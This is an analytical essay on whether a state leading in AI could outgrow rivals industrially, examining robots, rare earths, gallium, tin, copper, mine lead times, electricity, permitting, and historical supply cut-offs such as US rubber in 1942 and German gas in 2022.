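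Chinese factories also have fewer robots per worker. IFR counts 166 per 10,000 workers in China, compared with 1,220 in South Korea and 449 in Germany, and ranks the United States above China. At that ratio, China's 2 million robots imply about 120 million factory workers. If AI can make human workers much more productive before there are many robots, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, China has far more factory workers for it to direct.

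Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between two Forethought researchers, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one. A rough calculation shows what this would take. Suppose both countries' industries double every T years once they have the necessary AI, and China starts out R times as large. To draw level by the time China begins, the United States would need a head start of

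T × log₂ R.

With Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, the United States needs a lead of 3.8 years if R is 9.2, the ratio of Chinese to American robot installations. If R is about 1.7, the ratio for manufacturing as a whole, a lead of 11 months is enough. The right ratio is probably between the two, because machine-building matters more to this kind of growth than food processing does, but robot installations are only one part of it. At either ratio, the six-month lead that Kokotajlo and Davidson debated would be too short, unless the American AI also made American industry grow faster than China's.

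China would still need AI capable of running its factories, and chips to run it on. If American export controls held China back for four years, it could lose its advantage on either measure. The United States also has allies to buy from. Together with Japan, South Korea and Germany, it installed about 130,000 industrial robots in 2025, just over a third of China's total. But installations understate what these allies could contribute, because Japan exports many of the robots it makes, and both Japan and Germany are strong in the machine tools that China lacks. An American lead in robots would depend on imports from these allies for years.

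### Better control for simpler machines

Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so people had to program every movement. The machines can do much more when a person controls them. Workers have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. If people can do that with a hook, a capable AI might be able to do similar work with a cheap gripper.

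Recent results partly support this. Figure, an American company, tested its humanoids on household tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for an AI model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The improvement came from better training rather than better gears or motors. But it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from the hardware.

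If Binder is right, a leading state would need fewer of the parts that Epoch found scarce. It could give robots simple grippers instead of hands with dozens of small actuators, or mount a tool directly on an arm. It could also install better AI in some of the 5 million industrial robots that factories already own, without making any new gears. China would gain most from this if it had comparable AI, because its factories own about two-fifths of those robots.

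Clever control can't make up for every weakness in a machine, however. Suppose a worn joint has one arcminute of play, which is a sixtieth of a degree or 0.00029 radians. At the end of a one-metre arm, the tool can then move by

1,000 mm × 0.00029 ≈ 0.3 mm.

An AI watching through a camera could correct a simple robot's positioning errors as it puts a bolt in a hole. Grinding a gear to within 3 micrometres requires about 100 times the accuracy, and the grinder has to maintain that accuracy while the wheel pushes against the metal and vibrates, often too fast for a camera and motor to correct. Simple robots might therefore take over much of the carrying and assembly in a new factory while the leading state still imports its best grinding machines.

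## Minerals, electricity and permits

Robot factories can multiply only as fast as the supply of metal and electricity allows. The United States has deposits of most minerals but lacks the refineries to process them, and a new mine can take well over a decade to open. Power equipment has waiting lists of several years. Much of the delay comes from permits and financing, which a government could speed up in an emergency. It would still have to dig the mines and learn how to refine the ore.

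### Ore without refineries

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strong magnets in robot motors, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working when they get hot. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States has a good deposit at Mountain Pass in California, but until July 2025 the mine's owner, MP Materials, sold some of its ore unrefined, mainly to Chinese customers.

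Refining is difficult because the metals behave almost identically. A refinery dissolves them in acid and mixes the liquid with an oily solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each tank improves the ratio between two metals by a factor of 1.5. Getting from equal amounts to about 1,000 parts of one for each part of the other then takes 17 tanks, since

1.5¹⁷ ≈ 985.

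Separation plants need hundreds of tanks because the ore contains many metals and the plant has to recover what each tank leaves behind. A change at one end can take weeks to reach the other. AI could help operators choose better settings, but they would still have to wait for the liquid to flow through the tanks. China has banned exports of this separation technology since December 2023, so newcomers have to develop much of it themselves.

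MP has made good progress with the lighter metals. MP Materials (2026) reported output of 840 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in the second quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier. The two metals make up about 30% of a magnet's weight, so a full year at that rate would supply roughly

840 × 4 ÷ 0.3 = 11,200 tonnes of magnets,

before losses in manufacturing. If a humanoid robot needs 3 kilograms of magnets (an assumed figure), that is enough for more than 3 million robots a year.

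The magnet factories are much further behind. MP started building its first one, in Fort Worth, Texas, in April 2022. In November 2025 it expected to begin commercial production by the end of the year, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). In August 2026, 52 months after construction began, it was still sending magnets to customers for testing, whereas TSMC brought its first Arizona fab into volume production in 43 months. MP is also building a much larger plant, 10X, which should raise the company's magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. It plans to start commissioning 10X in 2028.

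The heavier metals are harder to replace, because the ore at Mountain Pass contains very little dysprosium or terbium. MP Materials (2025) planned to start a separate refinery for them in mid-2026, with a target of 200 tonnes a year, enough for about 10,000 tonnes of magnets. But MP will have to buy some of the ore from other companies, so its refinery could still depend on foreign mines.

The US government guarantees MP a minimum price, which brought the company $17.6 million in the second quarter, but MP still made a net loss of $20.3 million. *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that the company did better in the third quarter, at least by a measure that leaves out some costs. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, said in 2025 that most rival projects "simply will not work at virtually any price". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but MP's record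 suggests that even a company with a working mine and government backing needs years to rebuild the later stages.

China's export controls affect the heavier rare earths most. Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths, some refining equipment and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. It then suspended the October controls for a year as part of a deal that AsiaOne traces to a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. American companies can buy more freely for now, but the April rule is still in force, so they still need permission for the metals they are least able to produce.

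### Gallium and other by-products

Gallium is a by-product of aluminium production. It occurs in small amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refineries can extract it while they turn bauxite into alumina, which smelters make into the metal. The supply of gallium therefore depends on demand for aluminium.

A rough calculation shows how little its price affects the refiner. Making a tonne of alumina takes about 2.3 tonnes of bauxite, which contains around 50 grams of gallium per tonne. A refinery that recovers a third of it gets

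2.3 × 50 ÷ 3 ≈ 38 grams.

At an assumed price of $800 a kilogram, the gallium is worth about $30, compared with roughly $350 for the alumina. Even if gallium doubled in price, no refinery would process much more bauxite just to get it.

But most refineries throw the gallium away, so there is plenty to recover before that limit matters. A refinery that makes a million tonnes of alumina a year could produce 38 tonnes of gallium, twice what the United States uses. The country has one large alumina refinery left, in Louisiana. In January 2026 the Defense Department agreed to invest $150 million there, partly to add equipment for extracting gallium. If the extraction works, that refinery could meet all of the country's demand for gallium.

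The refinery imports its bauxite from Jamaica, though, so American gallium would still come from foreign ore. China also imports most of its bauxite, mainly from Guinea. Stockpiling would be fairly easy for either country, because a year's supply of gallium for the United States takes only about a million tonnes of bauxite, or a few dozen shiploads.

Price has been the main obstacle to producing gallium outside China. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped making primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, and Schnebele lists new projects in several countries, including Kazakhstan, Greece and Australia. Chinese producers could undercut these projects too, but a government can guarantee a price, as the United States has done for MP.

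China's ban on gallium exports to the United States, which is suspended until late January 2027, also covers superhard materials, Global Times reports. These include synthetic diamond, which factories use to grind and cut hard parts. The ban could therefore slow production of precision gears as well as chips.

### A metal the United States lacks

The United States is short of tin ore as well as refineries. American companies stopped mining tin in 1993, and the country's known deposits, mostly in Alaska, are insignificant by world standards. In 2025 recycling was the only domestic source, according to the American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *US continues strengthening domestic supply chains to reduce reliance on foreign sources*. Recycling supplies roughly a quarter of the tin the country uses. Nearly every circuit board needs tin, because solder is mostly tin.

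EUV lithography machines also use tin to make their light, but they need little of it. Each machine fires about 50,000 droplets a second, each around 30 micrometres across and weighing a ten-millionth of a gram, so a machine that runs all year uses about 150 kilograms. A hundred machines would use 15 tonnes, while Americans recycle thousands of tonnes of tin each year. A government could therefore supply its lithography machines indefinitely by diverting recycled tin from less important uses, but it could not expand the whole electronics industry that way.

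China relies on imports for different minerals. It is one of the largest tin miners, but it gets nearly all its niobium, which strengthens steel, from Brazil. For some uses it could switch to vanadium or titanium, but it would have to redesign the steel.

Even a large deposit can run out quickly in a fast-growing economy. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, put American copper reserves and resources at 275 million tonnes, more than Canada's and Australia's combined, and consider this enough for the foreseeable future. About 70 million tonnes of copper are already in use in American wires, pipes and machines. Doubling that stock twice would take another 210 million tonnes, and a third doubling would take 280 million more. At Binder's rate of one doubling every 1.2 years, known American copper would run out in less than three years, even if miners could recover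 all of it. Builders could use aluminium for much of the wiring, and exploration would probably find more copper.

### How long a mine takes

Opening a mine usually takes much longer than building it. Bonakdarpour and colleagues studied lead times for the data company S&P Global, with support from the American mining industry's trade association, which wants faster permits. They cite an analysis of 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023:

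| Years, on average | Gold | Copper | Nickel | All 127 mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Decision to build | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Construction | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Total | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 15.7 |

The analysis has no separate figure for permits, which companies mostly seek before construction. The US government estimates that an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the damage a project might do, takes about four years for a mine on federal land. Before that study begins, agencies may take years to accept an application as complete.

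The American average depends heavily on which mines it includes. The three American mines among the 127 took an average of 13 years, less than the world average, but none was on federal land. The American average rises to 29 years when Bonakdarpour and colleagues add ten projects that have not opened and assume that those without a date will start in 2030. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives averages of 19.1 years for the United States and 15.5 for the world.

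Mine lead times, measured from discovery to opening, have risen, but probably by less than the headline figures suggest. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) finds an average of 14 years for 203 working mines and nearly 30 years for 29 that have not opened, and describes the nearly 30 years as five times the lead time of the 1990s. But the study covers only deposits discovered in 1990 or later. Any mine in the study that opened in 1999 took nine years at most, so the 1990s average is bound to look short.

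Measuring a mine's development time from discovery also counts years when nobody was trying to open it. Geologists found the lithium at Thacker Pass in Nevada in 1978, when there was little demand for it. The federal environmental review began in January 2020 and ended in approval a year later. Construction started in 2023, and the company plans to produce lithium from late 2027. Discovery to planned production spans 49 years, but fewer than eight of them come after the start of the review.

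A leading state trying to move quickly would start with known deposits like this one. The ten unopened American projects contain minerals worth an average of more than $100 billion per project at market prices, before extraction costs. For many metals, the state could therefore skip most of the exploration, which takes up much of the longest phase in the table.

### Finding more, recycling and redesign

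AI exploration has not yet produced much metal. KoBold Metals, the best-known company in the field, uses AI to decide where to drill. Its largest project is a copper deposit at Mingomba in Zambia that earlier companies had already found. KoBold's drilling showed that the deposit was richer than those companies had thought, but KoBold doesn't expect to produce copper there until the 2030s. Better exploration can save money and reduce wasted drilling, but it can't do much to shorten the time needed to build a deep mine.

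Recycling does yield real supply. Besides tin, it is the only American source of tungsten, chromium, antimony and several other metals. But it works much less well in a fast-growing economy, because today's scrap comes from the smaller number of products that people bought years ago. If products last L years and output doubles every T years, scrap can supply at most

2^(−L/T)

of current demand, even with perfect recovery. With products that last ten years and growth of 2% a year, the share is 82%. If output doubles every 1.2 years, it falls to 0.3%. A government could also melt down cars and appliances that still work, but only once.

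Redesign has a better record, although people, not AI, did most of it. Since 2021 BMW has sold electric cars whose motors use copper coils in place of permanent magnets, so they need no rare earths. These motors are more complicated, and a robot's small joints have less room for the extra coils. AI redesign is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a magnet without rare earths that it had designed with AI in about three months. It had made samples but was still far from supplying motor factories.

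A leading state could combine these methods, for instance by putting magnet-free motors in vehicles and saving its dysprosium for robots that run hot. It would then need less metal, and it could start before any new mine opened.

### Electricity

In the build-out that follows once AI can do all human work, Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double for the first time. The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity and added 53 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Doubling capacity in four years would mean adding

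1,300 ÷ 4 = 325 gigawatts a year,

or six times as much. Developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, still only about a quarter of that.

China already builds faster than this. Its National Energy Administration reported 3,890 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up 16%, or about 540 gigawatts, in a year. At that rate, capacity would double in under five years. However, most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt than a nuclear plant, and Chinese electricity use grew by only about 5% in 2025. Even so, with human workers, a large equipment industry and quick approvals, China has come surprisingly close to the construction pace that Binder's model requires.

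In the United States, equipment is a large part of the delay. GE Vernova, the main American maker of large gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts. That was more than four years of production, even at the higher rate it planned of about 20 gigawatts a year. Its main competitors, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, are German and Japanese. China has had trouble making the largest gas turbines and relies much more on coal.

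The United States relies more on imports for transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and customers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that imports made up about 80% of the American supply of large power transformers. Buyers waited 128 weeks on average, or about two and a half years, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The special steel in the core is another weak point, because only one American company makes it.

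Losing transformer imports would hurt, but the leader could probably recover faster than from losing lithography machines, because American companies already know how to make transformers. If domestic factories supply 20% of what the country needs, their output has to grow fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings. At five months per doubling, which is possible under Binder's fastest estimates, that would take about a year. Robots could help a great deal, because workers still wind many of the copper coils by hand. Today's expansion is much slower. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

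Finished power plants also need a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American project completed in 2023 had requested its connection about five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008. Grid operators have to check whether each new plant would overload the lines, and decide who should pay to strengthen them. Large customers also wait for connections, and in Northern Virginia the utility Dominion has told some data-centre developers to expect up to seven years.

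AI could speed up grid connection studies, since they are mostly calculations. It would help less when a connection needs a new power line. Some companies avoid the wait for a connection by generating their own power. xAI ran part of its Memphis data centre on mobile gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Small turbines burn more fuel for the same power, but a leading state could accept that for a few essential factories.

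Solar panels with batteries are another quick option, because a large solar farm takes only a year or two to build. But the United States would then depend on China, which dominates the production of both panels and batteries.

### Permits

The approvals a project needs depend on where it is and who pays for it. The table lists the main US approvals, with a slow example of each kind of project.

| Project | Main approvals | Slow example |
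|---|---|---|
| Mine on federal land | Federal plan of operations and environmental review; state permits for air, water and waste | Resolution copper mine, Arizona: discovery in 1995, possible opening in the mid-2030s |
| Long power line | Federal review of any federal land; approval from each state; agreements with landowners | SunZia, New Mexico to Arizona: proposal in 2006, start of construction in 2023 |
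| Chip fab | Air and wastewater permits; local building permits; federal review if the project affects wetlands or takes certain subsidies | Micron, New York: announcement in October 2022, start of construction in January 2026 |

A fab can get through permitting much faster. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started building on desert land 11 months later. Micron's site included wetlands, so its project went through a full environmental review. Weak demand for memory chips in 2023 may also have made the company less eager to start. A government that wants fabs quickly can save years by choosing dry, empty land.

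Power lines are harder to place, because one objection anywhere along the route can delay the whole line. SunZia's developers had to reroute the line to avoid interfering with a missile range. Chinese grid companies, by contrast, often build lines of more than 1,000 kilometres within two or three years of approval.

Recent changes in American law have mostly favoured builders. In October 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised fabs from federal environmental review. President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, and that April the Department of the Interior set a limit of about 28 days for full reviews of energy and mineral projects, and 14 days for shorter ones. The department approved a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after 11 days, though this was an easy case because companies had mined the site before. Since July 2025, developers have also been able to pay for a review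 with a deadline of a year or less.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made it harder for opponents to win lawsuits against federal approvals. In a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, it ruled that judges must give agencies much more leeway. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells the railway would serve.

Native American tribes consider the site of the Resolution mine sacred. A federal appeals court blocked the land exchange the mine needed, but lifted its order in March 2026. The mine's environmental impact statement received final approval the same month. Manalo reports that Arizona still has to decide on the mine's water use, air permits and handling of tailings (the residue left after processing ore), and that further lawsuits are possible.

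Local opposition can also stop projects that federal officials support, and it has blocked or delayed data centres in several states. People may be more willing to accept a fab that employs thousands, but fabs also need a lot of water and electricity.

Permits can be quicker without overriding the people who live nearby. According to Argus Media, Caitlin Cleveland, industry minister of Canada's Northwest Territories, says permits there take 31 months on average and credits early talks and shared management with indigenous governments. She compares this with a global norm of more than ten years, which looks too high because S&P's average for everything before construction, including exploration, is 13.4 years.

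### What an emergency government could waive

American law already has a model for a near-total waiver. Since 2005 the secretary of homeland security has been able to waive any law that would delay building barriers on the border, and courts can hear only constitutional challenges to those waivers. Congress could create a similar power for mines, power lines and fabs. The government would still owe compensation to people whose land it took.

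The Second World War suggests how fast a state could build. In early 1943 the US government began taking land at Hanford in Washington state to make plutonium. The first reactor started up about 19 months later, in September 1944, although nobody had built one of that size before. The haste also led to radioactive waste leaking into the ground, and the cleanup continues more than 80 years later.

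The next table estimates how much time a waiver could save for a mine at a known deposit. The four years for the review and the times for the decision and construction come from the S&P study. The two years for further drilling and design are an assumption. It is also an assumption that AI and robots would halve the time needed for the remaining steps.

| Step | Ordinary years | With a waiver | With a waiver, AI and robots |
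|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling and design | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Environmental review | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision to build | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Total | 9.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Companies often do some of this work during the review, so the real saving would be smaller. A waiver also wouldn't stop people from opposing a mine. Ecuador licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later, after protests over a nearby water source. An American government with emergency powers could resist opposition for longer, but it would still face elections, and opponents could block roads or refuse to work.

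### Whether a cheap mineral can stop growth

Binder finds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. If mining became ten times as expensive, it would take up about 10% of output, leaving 90% for the rest of the economy instead of 99%, a loss of about a tenth.

A country can't get a metal by paying more if nobody will sell it. American mines produced minerals worth $112 billion in 2025, while industries that rely on minerals produced $4.09 trillion, more than an eighth of the economy, according to USGS's *Value of U.S. mineral production rose last year* (2026). Losing a dollar's worth of minerals could therefore stop many dollars of production.

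Who is right depends on the metal. Ordinary rock contains a little of almost everything, including about 4 grams of dysprosium per tonne, so getting 200 tonnes a year from it would take 50 million tonnes of rock, even without losses. If mining, grinding and refining cost $100 per tonne of rock (an invented figure), the bill would be $5 billion a year. That is a very high price for 200 tonnes of metal, but less than 0.02% of American GDP. Tin is scarcer, at about 2 grams per tonne, and the United States uses around 40,000 tonnes a year. Getting that much from ordinary rock would take 20 billion tonnes of rock a year, more than twice the weight of all the coal the world mines in a year. At the same $100 per tonne, it would cost $2 trillion, and the leader would ration tin and redesign products to use less of it long before spending that much.

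Binder's argument therefore works for dysprosium and other metals that industry needs in small amounts, provided that the leader has time to build the mine and the refinery. Time is the weaker part of his case. In an economy that doubles every 1.2 years, demand grows while miners are still at work. A mine that takes 15.7 years to open would have to suit an economy

2^(15.7 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 8,700 times

as large as the one that planned it, which is obviously impossible. With a waiver and 4.3 years the factor is 12, and with robots as well it is about 3.6. Growth at Binder's pace would therefore require something like emergency permits for mines, or large stocks of metal to cover the first years.

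A leading state could use money and law to remove most of the 5.5 years that the review and the decision take in the earlier table. It could also pay for spare refineries and move essential factories to the front of the queue for transformers. Digging time is harder to cut. At Resolution, workers took about six years to sink one shaft more than two kilometres deep, finishing in 2014. Only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft, and they have to blast the rock, clear it and line the walls before going deeper. Robots could work around the clock, but adding more of them would soon stop helping. A state that needs minerals quickly might do better to mine a lower-grade deposit near the surface.

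## How countries coped when supplies were cut off

A leading state that can't open a mine or copy a lithography machine in time may still get through a cut-off by drawing on stocks, buying from other suppliers and giving up the least important uses. If these measures are enough, foreign suppliers lose most of their leverage long before the state has replaced all its imports. The best evidence comes from countries that lost a major import at short notice, as the United States did with rubber in 1942, Japan with rare earths in 2010 and Germany with gas in 2022.

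### A sudden break or a gradual one

In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the rest of the world, Tom Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader that produced 60% of the world's output would keep that share, but it would need 1.6 doublings to regain its old output. At Binder's rate of one doubling every 1.2 years, that would take just under two years.

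The other way is to separate gradually, replacing foreign inputs one at a time while trade continues. Output never falls, but it grows more slowly than it would with full trade. Davidson finds this path especially plausible, and a rough calculation supports him. At Binder's rate an economy grows 18-fold in five years. If the work of replacing imports slowed growth by a fifth, it would still grow tenfold. An economy that first shrank to a third and then grew at full speed would reach only six times its original size, and would take nine and a half years to overtake the gradual one. (In reality it would grow slowly just after the break and might later regain some of the lost ground.)

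A leading state that could manage without its foreign suppliers may never need to break with them, because each side's bargaining power depends on how it would fare if talks failed. Suppose that losing access to foreign lithography machines would cost the leader $50 billion a year, and that replacing them would take six years. The leader would pay up to $300 billion to avoid a cut-off. If stocks and substitutes reduced the damage to $10 billion a year, and the replacement time fell to three years, it would pay at most $30 billion. The supplier's leverage would have fallen by 90%, even though the leader was still importing every machine.

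### Synthetic rubber, 1941–1945

In early 1942 Japan conquered most of South-East Asia and cut the United States off from 97% of its natural rubber. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) finds that no other wartime import was as hard to replace. About 70% of rubber went into tyres, for which there was no good substitute.

The German company IG Farben had already developed a general-purpose synthetic rubber, Buna S, in 1929, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American patents, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. Buna S is made from three parts butadiene and one part styrene. American companies already sold styrene, but none made butadiene in large quantities. The US government paid for nearly all of the 51 plants the programme needed, at a cost of about $700 million, and leased them to companies for a dollar a year. It also exempted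 the companies from antitrust law so that they could share patents.

The table gives the results in thousands of long tons, each 1.6% heavier than a metric tonne. The synthetic output figures come from the Polymer Science Learning Center, except the 1941 figure, which comes from American Affairs.

| Year | Buna S made | Natural rubber used | Reclaimed rubber used | Natural rubber in stock at year end |
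|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.2 | 775 | 251 | 533 |
| 1942 | 4 | 377 | 255 | 422 |
| 1943 | 182 | 318 | 291 | 140 |
| 1944 | 670 | 144 | 251 | 94 |
| 1945 | 756 | 105 | 241 | 45 |

Synthetic rubber hardly helped in 1942, so the United States lived mainly on its stocks. These peaked in April at 634,000 long tons, about ten months' supply at the previous year's rate of use. Rationing made the stocks last much longer. The government stopped sales of new tyres to ordinary motorists straight after Pearl Harbor, and total use of natural and synthetic rubber halved within a year. In September the Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt had appointed, recommended nationwide petrol rationing, a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. These measures were meant to save tyres, as most of the country had plenty of petrol.

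Scrap rubber helped less than advertised. In under four weeks in the summer of 1942, Americans handed in about 400,000 long tons of old tyres, hot-water bottles and other rubber goods. But factories used only 16% more reclaimed rubber in 1943, the peak year, than in 1941. Reclaimed rubber's share of all the rubber used rose from 24% to nearly 40%, mostly because factories were using much less natural rubber. Tyres made with reclaimed rubber also lasted less than half as long.

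Some of the new plants went up quickly. In West Virginia, builders started on a unit to make butadiene from alcohol in April 1942, and it was running by January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The planners had relied mainly on petroleum because they expected it to be cheaper in the long run, but nobody had run the main petroleum process on a large scale. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944, and then produced less than planned. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol plants had made three-quarters of the country's butadiene. A leading state that relied entirely on a new kind of lithography, as Kokotajlo suggests it might, would also risk delays and low output, but would have no second process to fall back on.

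American Affairs calls the synthetic rubber programme a triumph and finds that output caught up with wartime demand in the second quarter of 1944, about 28 months after Pearl Harbor. Standard Oil's Frank Howard had predicted in 1941 that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months. Field is less impressed, because manufacturers had to mix natural rubber into almost everything they made from synthetic rubber, and aircraft tyres could use only natural rubber. In 1945 officials expected natural rubber to run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan. By a strict definition of essential needs, the country had still not replaced its rubber imports when the war ended.

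Field thinks the government could have avoided most of the trouble by buying more rubber before the war. Jesse Jones, who controlled the money, wanted to wait for lower prices, and the stockpile reached barely half its target. An extra 1.34 million long tons, equal to all the synthetic rubber made during the war, would have cost about $780 million to buy and store, while building and running the synthetic plants cost more than $2 billion. Many people had foreseen the cut-off, including Dwight Eisenhower, who as an army major in 1930 proposed growing guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Congress funded this in March 1942, but guayule takes four years to mature.

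### Germany's gas in 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied about half of Germany's imported gas. In March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast that losing all Russian energy would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the first year, a forecast they revisit in *What if?* (2024). Others expected much worse. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and a study with lobby funding predicted a loss of almost 13%.

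The main reason for these differences was the elasticity of substitution, on which Jones and Tonetti's results also depend. This is the percentage by which users cut their use of one input, relative to others, when its relative price rises by 1%. If gas becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs and factories use 1% less of it relative to them, the elasticity is 0.1. If the elasticity is zero, users cannot switch at all, and a country that loses 30% of its gas loses 30% of its output.

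In their most severe case, Bachmann and colleagues assumed a 30% shortage and an elasticity of 0.1. Gas accounted for only about 1% of German spending. Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links then gives output, compared with its normal level, as

(0.01 × 0.7⁻⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/9) ≈ 0.977,

where −9 is (0.1 − 1) ÷ 0.1. Output falls by 2.3%. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would fall by only 0.4%. The economists rounded their highest estimate up to 3% because the model left out some effects, such as a fall in consumer demand.

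Russia stopped nearly all pipeline deliveries in late summer. German GDP still grew by 1.8% in 2022, then shrank by 0.3% in 2023. A fairer test compares output with the consensus forecast that German research institutes made in spring 2022. From July 2022 to June 2023 the forecast was 1.9% higher than actual output on average, and by the end of that year the gap had grown to 3%. Bachmann and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the damage, since other shocks may have contributed. Their estimates were much closer than the predictions of collapse, but the gap was at the pessimistic end of their range. This gives some support to Geerolf's argument, in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* (2023), that their methods were biased towards small losses.

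Germany coped with the loss of Russian gas by using less and buying more from other suppliers. Estimates of Russia's share of German gas before the war range from 40% for 2021 to 55% for 2020. German gas use fell by about 20%, so new suppliers must have covered the other 20 to 35 percentage points, or between half and two-thirds of the loss. Most of the extra gas came through pipelines from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. Germany's first terminal for liquefied gas opened in December 2022, ten months after the invasion of Ukraine. To use less gas, households turned down their heating, and some companies imported products that take a lot of gas to make.

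Germany produced hardly any of the gas that replaced Russian supplies. It switched from one foreign supplier to several, which it could do because many countries sell gas and Norwegian gas burns just as well as Russian gas. A chipmaker that lost access to ASML would have no other supplier.

### Japan's rare earths after 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan, which made up around 90% of Japan's supply, then stopped for about two months. Bachmann and colleagues mention that some researchers doubt the embargo was fully effective, but it seems to have pushed Japanese companies to find substitutes. China had also cut its export quotas to all countries, and by the summer of 2011 the prices of several of these metals had risen roughly tenfold.

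Japanese companies first cut their use of rare earths. Glassmakers, for example, began to recycle the cerium powder they use for polishing. Within about two years, Japan's total use had fallen by roughly half.

Developing new supply took longer. In 2011 a Japanese state-owned company and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a rich mine but no working refinery. Lynas started up a refinery in Malaysia in late 2012, just as prices were collapsing, and survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased the terms of their loan. Japan took eight years to reduce its dependence on China by a third. By 2018 China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to about 60%, and it has stayed near that level.

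Japan is more exposed than the average suggests for the heavier metals dysprosium and terbium, which it still gets almost entirely from China. Lynas first produced dysprosium in May 2025, nearly fifteen years after the embargo. Redesign was quicker in this case. In 2016 Honda began selling a hybrid car whose motor used neither metal. So Japan is much better prepared for a short embargo than it was in 2010, but a long one could still stop some of its factories.

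### Essential uses

All three countries got by with much less of the missing import than they had been using. This fits what the economist Mancur Olson concluded from studying Britain's wartime food supply. *Economic warfare* (Harrison, 2019) summarises his conclusion as "there are no essential goods; there are only essential uses". Britain needed calories, for instance, but they didn't have to come from imported wheat. Farmers could plough up pasture to grow grain, and millers could turn more of each grain into flour.

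The First World War fits his argument well. When the war began, Britain produced 35% of its own food and Germany 80%, yet the British were adequately fed while Germans went hungry. Broadberry and Vonyó, in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the Allied blockade. Most of the fall came from the collapse of Germany's own farming, as the army took too many people and resources.

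Specialised parts have also sometimes been easier to do without than planners expected. In 1943 American bombers attacked the factories at Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. German engineers redesigned machines to use fewer or simpler bearings, and the government drew on stocks, moved production elsewhere and bought from Sweden. American investigators found after the war that the raids had not measurably reduced essential war production. Harrison and Voth, who studied economic warfare between Britain and Germany in that war, conclude that Allied pressure on the German economy largely succeeded, but only together with losses on the battlefield and much later than the Allies had hoped.

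The objection to applying Olson's argument to chipmaking is that specialised inputs are the hardest to replace, especially in the first months. Germany still had usable factories for making bearings and workers who knew the trade. Rubber was harder to replace, and Field thinks the shortage probably made it impossible to invade France in 1943. When chips ran short in 2021, carmakers dropped features such as wireless phone charging and saved chips for more important functions, but they still built millions fewer cars than planned.

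A severe shortage also does far more damage than a moderate one. By the same formula, losing 90% of its gas instead of 30% would have cut Germany's output by 83% with an elasticity of 0.1, compared with 8% at 0.5. Since substitution gets easier with time, a country might start near the larger loss and move towards the smaller one over several years. According to a VoxEU summary of the gas study, losses depend heavily on how long people have to adjust, though zero substitution is implausible even in the short run. Stocks are valuable because they let a country delay the worst of the shortage until it has had time to adjust.

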